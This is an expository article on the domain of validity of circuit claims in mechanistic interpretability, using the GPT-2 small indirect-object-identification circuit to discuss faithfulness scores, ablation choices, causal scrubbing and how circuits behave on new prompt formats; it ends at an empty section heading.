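# The domain of validity of circuit claims in mechanistic interpretability

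## Circuits, faithfulness and the indirect object example

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a network performs well, but nobody designs the resulting computations, so researchers have to reverse-engineer them. Many of their findings are circuit claims, which are claims that a small part of a network produces a certain behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. The evidence comes from experiments on particular inputs, usually sentences that the researchers built for the purpose. The domain of validity of a circuit claim is the set of inputs on which the claim is true, within the stated tolerance. That set may be wider than the inputs tested, or narrower than the wording of the claim suggests.

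### The transformer and its residual stream

Most circuit claims concern transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

Between input and output, the model keeps one vector for each token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to each other only through the stream.

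Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each earlier position (how strongly it "attends" there), takes information from the heavily weighted positions and writes it at the current one. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. We use "component" for any unit of analysis, whether a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Each component adds its contribution to the residual stream, so a researcher can alter one contribution without changing the others, at least until later components react to the change.

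### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a component's activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input, with something that lacks the information of interest, then running the rest of the network. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on that component. The choice of replacement matters. Zero is the simplest, but it is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the average activation as a fixed offset. Many researchers therefore use the component's average over some set of inputs, or its value on one other input.

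Using the value from another input gives activation patching, which allows much finer questions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find the components that handle the landmark, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. The clean run: the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves all its activations.
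2. The corrupted run: the model processes "The Louvre is in", and the researcher saves those activations too.
3. The patched run: the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the corrupted run.

If the logit for "Rome" now falls relative to "Paris", the component carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating the third run for each component shows where that information travels.

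Noising, in Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, patches corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising patches clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a component C fires only when A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the output. If C needs the right signal from only one of them, corrupting one has no effect, and restoring one is enough.

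Either way, patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the researcher's choice of prompts determines which components it can find. If the corrupted prompt were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would locate the components that register the language. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that only register that the answer is a country, since that is true for both prompts.

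### Circuits and the faithfulness score

The components and their connections form a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one node to a later node that receives its output through the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that the researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers found the first circuits by patching manually, which was slow. Automated methods now do much of the searching. A common one, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate, with little compute, how much ablating each edge would change the output.

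To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the score in its current normalized form:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

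Here m is the logit difference averaged over a set of inputs, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Older papers, and some recent ones, use the simple ratio m(C)/m(G) instead. The two measures agree when the empty circuit has a logit difference of zero, but can differ when it does not. For example, if m(G) = 4 and m(C) = 3, the simple ratio is 0.75 regardless of m(∅), while the normalized score is about 0.67 if m(∅) = 1 and about 0.83 if m(∅) = −2.

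Either version can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so neither is an ordinary percentage. Some heads consistently lower the logit of the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits that scored 0.20 and 3.48 on two kinds of garden-path sentence (sentences whose opening invites a misreading). The second circuit favoured one reading over the other more than three times as strongly as the model did, so it matches the model poorly. Scores fall below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty baseline.

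Averages can also hide variation between prompts. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, computes a simple ratio for each pair of prompts and adds edges to the circuit until the average ratio is between 99% and 101%. An average of 100% could come from one pair at 60% and another at 140%.

The score also depends on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier works and found no two alike. The works differed in whether they ablated nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated at every token position or only at some. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on published circuits, the scores often changed substantially. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit,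 and that the method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. A score such as "87% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the inputs and the ablation method that produced it.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

That 87% belongs to the best-known circuit in the field, which will serve as an example throughout. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model was already tiny compared with the leading models of 2022, and circuit research has since moved on to models with billions of parameters. But their study was, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt until then to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model, and researchers have since used it to test new methods and examine new doubts.

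In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues tested this with 15 sentence templates, which they filled at random from lists of 100 English first names, 20 common words for places and 20 for objects. Each template had two versions, one with the subject first and one with the indirect object first. Every filler was one token long so that positions lined up across sentences. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

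According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit implements an algorithm of three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Suppress any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They found 26 attention heads of seven types by working backwards from the output. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits, using a sentence with three random names as the corrupted input, and found that a few heads in the last layers had large effects. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on towards the input. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

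| Type | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject to the token after its first mention |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the subject's second mention, attend to the first and signal that the token is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same signal by another route, through the token after the first mention |
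| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Move names mainly when ablation has removed the regular name movers |

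The evidence for these roles varies in strength. It is good for the name movers, which put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first appeared in the sentence. The position signal had the larger effect, and reversing it alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model favoured the wrong name. The evidence is weaker for the induction and duplicate token heads. Wang and colleagues describe two of the induction heads and one duplicate token head as "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are hard to interpret, and they skipped some checks on both types for lack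 of time.

The overall test used mean ablation, replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over a second set of sentences. These sentences used the same templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the averages don't indicate which name to suppress. They do preserve whatever is constant across those sentences, including the fact that a name should come next. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how the model chooses between two names in a sentence of this form, but not about how it comes to expect a name at all.

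Under that test, the circuit's average logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, below the full model's 3.56. The 87% is the ratio of the circuit's average to the model's. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later got almost the same figure, 0.895, on 200 prompts of the original format, so the number itself seems reliable.

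The 26 heads' score of 87% supports less than it may appear to, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running in this test. In a separate experiment, the model could no longer do the task once they removed all the MLP blocks after the first. The score also doesn't single out these 26 heads. A smaller circuit with about half as many heads, and no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

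Wang and colleagues included the extra heads because of a second criterion, completeness: if one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still behave alike. When all three name movers were removed, the model's logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over. A circuit without those backup heads would have failed. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or one whole type at a time. However, a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly the size of the whole effect. They acknowledge that their circuit does not pass the hardest tests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) caution against speaking of "the" IOI circuit, since other settings or inputs may yield different, equally valid circuits.

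All of these numbers come from the same 15 templates, and Heimersheim and Nanda state that activation patching supports no statement about a model's behaviour outside the prompts used. The field aims for much more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, and traces the field to the question of how a model solves a general class of problems. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by suppressing the repeated name" sounds like an answer to that kind of question. But people also write sentences with three names, in the passive, or with both names repeated, and on some such prompts the circuit behaves differently from the model. Wang and colleagues found the circuit on templates, so the range of inputs on which their account is true remains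 an open question.

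## What a circuit claim says about its inputs

Circuit claims usually take the form "circuit C implements behaviour B in model M", where C is a subgraph of M. This form doesn't specify any inputs, even though every experiment supporting the claim used particular ones. At least five sets of inputs matter to such a claim, and they are easy to confuse because several of them are often the same in a single study.

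| Term | Meaning | In the IOI study |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery distribution | The inputs on which researchers found the circuit | Sentences from the 15 templates |
| Evaluation distribution | The inputs on which they tested it | More sentences from the same 15 templates |
| Reference distribution | The inputs that supply the replacement activations | The same templates with three unrelated names |
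| Intended domain | The inputs about which the author of a claim means to speak | For "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by suppressing the repeated name", presumably English sentences in general that mention a giver and a recipient |
| Domain of validity | The inputs on which the claim is true to the stated tolerance | Unknown |

A distribution is a set of inputs together with how often each kind occurs, and the frequencies will matter as much as the set.

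The circuit a researcher finds depends on the discovery distribution. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common search method returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. A circuit may overfit to accidental cues in its dataset. Testing on new sentences from the same templates guards against overfitting to particular names, but not to the templates themselves.

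The reference distribution is the easiest to overlook, since its inputs never appear in the wording of a claim. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) re-tested three published circuits, including the IOI circuit. They used resample ablation, which replaces each ablated activation with its value on one randomly chosen "corrupted" sentence. In the original dataset, the clean and corrupted IOI sentences differed only in the names they contained. They let the object and the place differ as well, which makes the test harder even though the clean sentences stay the same.

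Another of their circuits, which predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, shows how much the reference input can matter. In 7 of the 10 worst cases, the replacement activations came from the same corrupted input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" in these cases, even though the clean input contained no such parameter. These failures depend on both inputs, so the clean prompts alone would not explain them.

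### The claim with its inputs written in

To write the full claim, draw an input x from a distribution D and a reference input r from a distribution R. Let M(x) be the model's output on x, and let C(x; r) be the output on x when everything outside the circuit takes its activation from r. The claim is then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D,\; r \sim R}\big[\, d_m\big(M(x),\, C(x; r)\big) \le \varepsilon \,\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \delta$$

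Here d is the distance between the two outputs under a metric m, ε is the tolerance, and δ is the largest share of cases that may exceed it. In words: for inputs from D, with replacement activations from R, the circuit's output is within ε of the model's with probability at least 1 − δ. (With mean ablation, a single average over R takes the place of r, and only x varies.)

The published IOI result specifies D, R and m, but instead of ε and δ it gives only a gap of 0.46 between the circuit's average and the model's. A claim about averages barely constrains the result on any one prompt. The table shows three hypothetical circuits on 100 prompts. The model's logit difference is 4.0 on every prompt. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

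| Circuit | Score on 90 prompts | Score on the other 10 | Ratio of means | Average distance from the model | Prompts within 1.0 of the model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on ten | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 90 | 10 |
| Slightly weak throughout | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Overshoots, and fails on ten | 4.67 | −2.0 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 90 | 10 |

The circuit that fails on ten prompts has an average of (90 × 4.0 − 10 × 2.0) / 100 = 3.4, so its ratio is 3.4/4.0 = 0.85. That ratio fairly describes the circuit that is slightly weak throughout, but it hides the fact that this one is perfect on 90 prompts and gives the wrong answer on the other ten. The overshooting circuit has a perfect ratio of 1.00 because its excess on 90 prompts cancels its failures on the other ten.

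Measuring the distance on each prompt before averaging partly fixes this. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness this way, for example as the average absolute or squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's. Errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, so the overshooting circuit comes out worst, at 1.2, but the other two circuits still tie at 0.6. An average distance of 0.6 means that at most 10% of prompts can be off by 6 or more, but up to 60% could still be off by 1 or more.

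The probability claim separates the circuit that is "slightly weak throughout" from the two that fail on ten prompts. With ε = 1.0, the weak circuit satisfies it with δ = 0, while the other two need δ = 0.1. But the claim doesn't measure how bad the exceptions are. If the first circuit scored −50 on its ten bad prompts, 90% of prompts would still be within tolerance, while the average would fall to −1.4. It therefore makes sense to report both the probability claim and the average.

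A stronger claim is that the distance is at most ε for every input in D. Random sampling can't establish this for a large D. Even if 100 random prompts all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Establishing the claim requires either testing every input in D or a formal proof, and testing every input is infeasible for most language model behaviours.

A circuit claim can be true on every input without identifying a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. A claim that fits the schema above therefore means only that C reproduces the model's output, not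 that C is the only part of the model that could.

The value of δ also depends on the mix of inputs in D. Suppose the ten bad prompts all come from one template, which supplies a tenth of the dataset. If another researcher tests the same circuit in the same model on a dataset where that template supplies a fifth of the prompts, the failure rate doubles to 20% and the ratio of means drops from 0.85 to 0.70. If the researcher leaves the template out, the failure rate is zero and the ratio is 1, so the circuit looks perfect.

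### The IOI circuit's worst cases

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso come close to filling in the whole schema for real circuits. They drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs for each task and tested all million pairs. Their metric was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. It takes in the model's predictions for every token in the vocabulary.

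For the IOI circuit, the average divergence was 5.15. It was at most 7.99 for 95% of the pairs, at most 9.25 for 99%, and 14.64 for the worst pair. Each percentile gives a pair of values for the schema, such as ε = 7.99 with δ = 0.05. The earlier 87% came from a milder test that ablated whole heads, used average activations and compared only two names. The two results are compatible because a circuit can get the choice between Mary and John mostly right while distorting much of the rest of the output.

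The percentiles describe a sample, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula for how well they carry over to D. With 1,282 independent draws, for instance, the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with probability 95%. Their own million pairs are not independent because they reuse the same sentences. Counting them conservatively as 1,000 draws gives about 92% confidence in the same bound.

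Many of the IOI circuit's worst failures involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesize that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary sentences and become active in these. Their dataset had only eight objects, so it's hard to know how far the pattern extends. But these sentences come from the original task, with no change of template or grammar, and an average would have hidden the pattern.

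A large divergence isn't always a serious failure, though. Another circuit they tested completes sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", where the next number should be higher than 41. In its worst cases, the clean year ended in a number like 94, which leaves very few valid completions, and the corrupted year ended in a number like 01, which leaves nearly all of them. The divergence reached 5.31, but the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases. None of the ten would count as a failure under a metric that compares only the top answers, so the domain of validity depends partly on the choice of metric.

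### When something goes wrong on a new input

Suppose somebody tests the IOI circuit on a sentence unlike any in D, and something goes wrong. This could refute the claim or only show where it stops applying, depending on which of three things went wrong.

The model may stop showing the behaviour. If GPT-2 small no longer gives "Mary" the higher logit on some sentence, it is not identifying the indirect object there, so the circuit has nothing to implement. This limits where the circuit claim applies. It counts against a claim that the model can identify indirect objects in general, but not against an account of how it does so when it succeeds. The circuit might still match the model on that sentence, with both giving the same wrong answer. The ratio of their logit differences is a poor way to check this, since it becomes unstable as the model's logit difference approaches zero.

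The model may show the behaviour by another mechanism. Imagine a text that has already said "John gave a drink to Mary" and then comes round to "John gave a drink to" again. The model could simply continue the repeated phrase, without working out which of two names occurs twice. If this is what happens, it refutes "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by suppressing the repeated name" as a claim about English sentences in general. A claim restricted to the 15 templates survives, and the new sentence marks its boundary. This kind of failure is hard to notice, because the output is still correct and the isolated circuit might also produce "Mary". Finding it takes an intervention in the full model, such as ablating the circuit to see whether the answer survives. Even then backup heads can blur the result. (A model may also combine several mechanisms within one task, in which case the boundary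 runs through the middle of the dataset.)

The isolated circuit may instead behave unlike the model, for example by answering "John" where the model answers "Mary". If the sentence belongs to D, this failure counts against the claim, and more such failures than δ permits refute it. If the sentence lies outside D, the failure refutes only a version of the claim with a wider domain. The cause is harder to establish. The circuit may lack a component that matters only on such sentences, or the model may have switched to another mechanism. The replacement activations may also not suit the sentence, perhaps because it has a different length and the positions no longer line up. The sensible next step is to repeat the test with a different R before concluding anything about the mechanism.

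### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

An account like the three-step IOI algorithm also describes what happens inside the model, so checking only that it reproduces the model's output is a fairly weak test. Researchers have developed two frameworks for testing such accounts, and in both, a hypothesis is true or false only relative to a set of inputs.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) starts from a dataset, a measure of the model's performance on it, and a hypothesis, which consists of a simple program and a mapping from the program's steps to parts of the network. Suppose that, under the hypothesis, component A only registers whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The algorithm makes every swap of this kind that the hypothesis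 permits, working back from the output to the input. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the algorithm takes its activation from a random input in the dataset. A correct hypothesis should leave the average performance unchanged.

In this procedure, the dataset supplies both the inputs to explain and the replacement activations, so D and R coincide. Two programs also count as equivalent if they agree on the whole dataset. In one experiment, Redwood tested a hypothesis about induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, after "A B … A" they predict "B". The experiment used web text filtered for places where induction is often helpful. A simple version of the hypothesis recovered 35% of the model's performance, and a version with several extra pathways recovered 86%. Both percentages are for the filtered text, and the same hypotheses might do better or worse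 on the rest of the web.

Redwood's researchers describe two limits that follow from this dependence. The algorithm can only make swaps for which the dataset contains a partner. If a hypothesis concerns texts with one particular name at several exact positions, the dataset may contain only one such text, which leaves nothing to swap it with. The algorithm also can't distinguish two features that always occur together. In the original IOI sentences, the repeated name is always the giver's name, so the hypotheses "suppress the name that occurs twice" and "suppress the name of the giver" permit the same swaps, and scrubbing on those sentences alone would give both the same score. Distinguishing them requires sentences where the giver's name is not the repeated one.

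Scrubbing also has the problem with averages. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with small artificial examples in which the right answer is known. In one, a program should add up a list of numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The last number in the list is always +1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that this number is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces it at random. The error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time, and rises to 4 a quarter of the time. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. The post recommends looking at individual samples instead, and mentions that researchers at Redwood had started to do so. It is not known how often errors cancel like this in real networks, but according to the post it probably happens mainly where a model performs its task badly.

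Causal abstraction is the more general framework. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models and compares them by interchange interventions. For example, the base input might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source input the same sentence with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave". In the algorithm, replacing the value of "name to suppress" (John) with its value on the source (Mary) changes the answer from Mary to John. If the network matches the algorithm, patching in the source activations that supposedly carry this information should change its answer in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

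Interchange interventions are a stricter test than checking answers. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a small network with two true-or-false inputs gives the right answer for all four input combinations but doesn't quite compute it in the proposed way. Six of the 32 interchange interventions (16 ordered pairs of combinations for each of two internal variables) give a different result from the algorithm, so the accuracy on this test is 81.25%.

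The accuracy is again an average over chosen inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) averages over every combination of base and source inputs from a set, while *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines accuracy over a dataset of counterfactual pairs. For realistic models, the number of pairs is enormous, so researchers sample them.

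*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general definition, which leaves much the same blanks to fill in as the schema: a measure of distance, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the distances into one number. The statistic can be the expected value. An earlier proposal uses the maximum distance, which amounts to a claim about every case. The paper's example compares a program that adds whole numbers with a cruder one that adds only multiples of ten. The expected error is 4.5, a value that never occurs in any single case. If each number is rounded down first, the crude program is exactly right when the last digits add up to less than 10 and off by 10 otherwise, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. It is more useful to know when the crude program is exact than to know that it is off by 4.5 on average.

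Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for this kind of description in neural networks. They use the results of pairwise interchange interventions to divide the inputs into a region where a hypothesis works well and a region where it doesn't, then ask what distinguishes the two. It would be useful to know whether this method, applied to the IOI circuit, would identify prompts with romantic objects as such a region.

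The kiss example also shows how an algorithm can imply a claim about inputs without mentioning any. The three-step IOI account has no variable for the object John gives, so if the account is complete, the object makes no difference. Philosophers of science call such insensitivity to background conditions stability or invariance, and it usually holds only over some range of conditions.

### Asking for an estimand

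Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that researchers borrow vocabulary from causal inference. They ask authors to state an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it. The estimand is separate from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. They also ask authors to say which interventions they mean and which rival hypotheses their evidence can't rule out.

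For activation patching, they write what the evidence establishes as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\,p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h_S := \tilde{h}_S),\, x)\,\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The left side is the average probability of output y over prompts from a distribution p when the researcher sets the activations of the components S to new values, and the right side is the same average without the intervention. So the experiment shows that changing S changes the output on average for those prompts. Researchers often then call S "the mechanism" for the behaviour, which would require S to be necessary and no other set of components to do the same job. Joshi and colleagues use "asked-for estimand" for the quantity that the claim's wording refers to, and "identified estimand" for the quantity that the method recovers.

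In the IOI case, the identified estimand is the ratio of two average logit differences over the 15 templates, under mean ablation with three-name sentences. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in English needs a different quantity, perhaps the share of such sentences in ordinary text on which the circuit's output stays within ε of the model's. If Wang and colleagues had tested a billion template sentences instead of 100,000, they would have estimated the ratio more precisely, but the difference between the two quantities would have stayed the same.

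The proposal also grades claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from associations through the effects of interventions to counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in one particular case. Joshi and colleagues place patching on the middle rung and necessity on the top one. This seems a little too strict for neural networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation, whereas a doctor can't both give and withhold a drug from the same patient. They would presumably reply that whether the model would have failed without a component still depends on what the experiment holds fixed. The IOI circuit supports this reply. If later heads can respond when the name movers are removed, the backup heads take over and the name movers look dispensable, but the name movers look essential if the researcher freezes the later heads.

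In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. Some of these claims generalized from a single distribution of inputs. The estimate is suggestive at best, because the coding assigns common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, and some researchers may have used these verbs loosely, by convention. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to immature terminology, not to unreliable findings.

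An estimand specifies which inputs a result covers, but it doesn't extend the result to others. For that, Joshi and colleagues point to the theory of transportability, which gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population carries over to another. They leave open whether such conditions can predict which prompts a finding about a language model will generalize to.

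## The indirect object circuit outside its template

IOI is the most-replicated task in circuit discovery, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits. Replications on the original templates can't show whether the account holds for other sentences. But the three-step algorithm is specific enough to yield a prediction about them. It suppresses any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice.

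### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues had already tested the full model on such sentences. When they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They left the circuit's behaviour on these sentences to future work.

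Nainani and colleagues took this up with two new prompt formats. DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", and TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench". The right answer is still "Mary". They ran the full model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each format:

| Format | Mentions of Mary | Mentions of John | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
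|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2 | 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3 | 2 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On both new formats, GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on average, though the lead shrinks with each extra mention of Mary. The algorithm doesn't predict this, because taken literally it has no name left to output on either format. A looser version that suppresses the most frequent name would answer "John" on TripleIO. Repetition clearly counts against a name, but something else must separate Mary from John. A rule that suppresses the giver doesn't fit well either, because John is the giver in all three formats and the rule doesn't explain why Mary's lead shrinks. John is also the last person mentioned in every prompt, so these prompts can't distinguish a model that tracks the giver from one that avoids the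 most recent name.

### S2 hacking

The isolated circuit outperforms the full model on both new formats, and it does slightly better on TripleIO than on the original prompts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation and called the effect S2 hacking. S2 is the subject's second mention, here the second "John". The effect depends on the circuit including each head only at particular token positions. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, because no other name repeats in the original prompts.

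In the full model, a DoubleIO prompt has the following effect:

1. The duplicate token and induction heads respond at the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", since both are repeats.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between those two tokens.
3. The name movers receive a mixed signal about which name to avoid, and Mary's lead shrinks.

In the isolated circuit, the same prompt has a different effect:

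1. Mean ablation overwrites the signal at the second "Mary" with an average from sentences where no name repeats.
2. Only "John" still registers as a repeat.
3. Head 8.6 attends more than twice as strongly to the second "John" as to the second "Mary".
4. The name movers avoid "John" and output "Mary".

The circuit's high scores come from the test procedure, and the full model does nothing similar. Part of the problem is that the experimenter has to mark which token is S2 before running the circuit. This is harmless on the original prompts, where only one name repeats. When both names repeat, the experimenter has to identify the giver, which is most of the model's task, and the ablation then builds that choice into the circuit.

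The distortion starts in duplicate token head 3.0 and spreads through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 to head 8.6. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. That probably helps explain how GPT-2 small still favours "Mary", but it does not explain why those heads single out "John".

### Does the circuit generalize?

Nainani and colleagues then used the original method to search for circuits on the new formats. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. To match the model more closely, they had to add paths from the repeated mentions of "Mary" to the heads that detect repeats, which added 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110. The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original, and share 92% and 85% of their edges with it, respectively. They conclude that the circuit "generalizes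 surprisingly well".

The overlap percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look. Adding 10 edges to a circuit of 110 gives an overlap of 110/120, or 92%, whether or not the old edges still matter. The search is better evidence, because it could have found different heads. The new circuits also vary in how well they match the model. On DoubleIO, the original circuit overshoots the model's logit difference by 0.60 and the new one undershoots it by 0.50, which is barely closer. On TripleIO, the gap shrinks from 1.95 to 0.25.

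"The circuit generalizes" could mean any of three things, and the evidence supports only one of them:

| Claim | Result on DoubleIO and TripleIO |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small uses the same components | Largely supported. The same heads have the largest effects, with input from more token positions. |
| GPT-2 small finds the answer by suppressing the repeated name | False as stated. Both names repeat, and the model still favours the right one. |
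| The isolated circuit reproduces the model's output | False. The circuit's logit difference is 1.3 and 2.6 times the model's. |

Which of these claims matters depends on how the circuit will be used. A researcher choosing which heads to edit needs the claim about components, someone predicting the model's answer on a new sentence needs the claim about the algorithm, and someone studying the small circuit in place of the whole model needs the claim about outputs.

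Repairing the algorithm would require a rule for choosing between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does better on DoubleIO when Mary comes before John, and that previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first. They suggest that the model's choice between the names happens at this head. The direction of the effect is puzzling, because head 2.2 feeds the heads that mark a name for suppression, so extra attention to Mary should make the model less likely to output Mary. Nainani and colleagues leave the details to future work.

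The distinction between accuracy and fidelity to the model also matters for more favourable results. *Certified Circuits* reruns an automated search on many random subsets of the prompts and keeps only the edges that the search selects consistently. On shifted prompts from a harder version of IOI, the resulting circuit in GPT-2 small reached 91% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. The paper counts this as successful generalization, which is right if the standard is accuracy. But on at least 12% of these prompts the circuit is right and the model is wrong, so the circuit can't be a good account of what the model does there.

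A circuit also has to work on the prompts it was found on before its transfer to other prompts means much. Most of the small GPT-2 circuits that Rai and colleagues found with edge attribution patching don't work on their own prompts. For instance, the circuit found on sentences that name the indirect object first scored −0.12 on sentences of that type.

### The same prompts under other ablations

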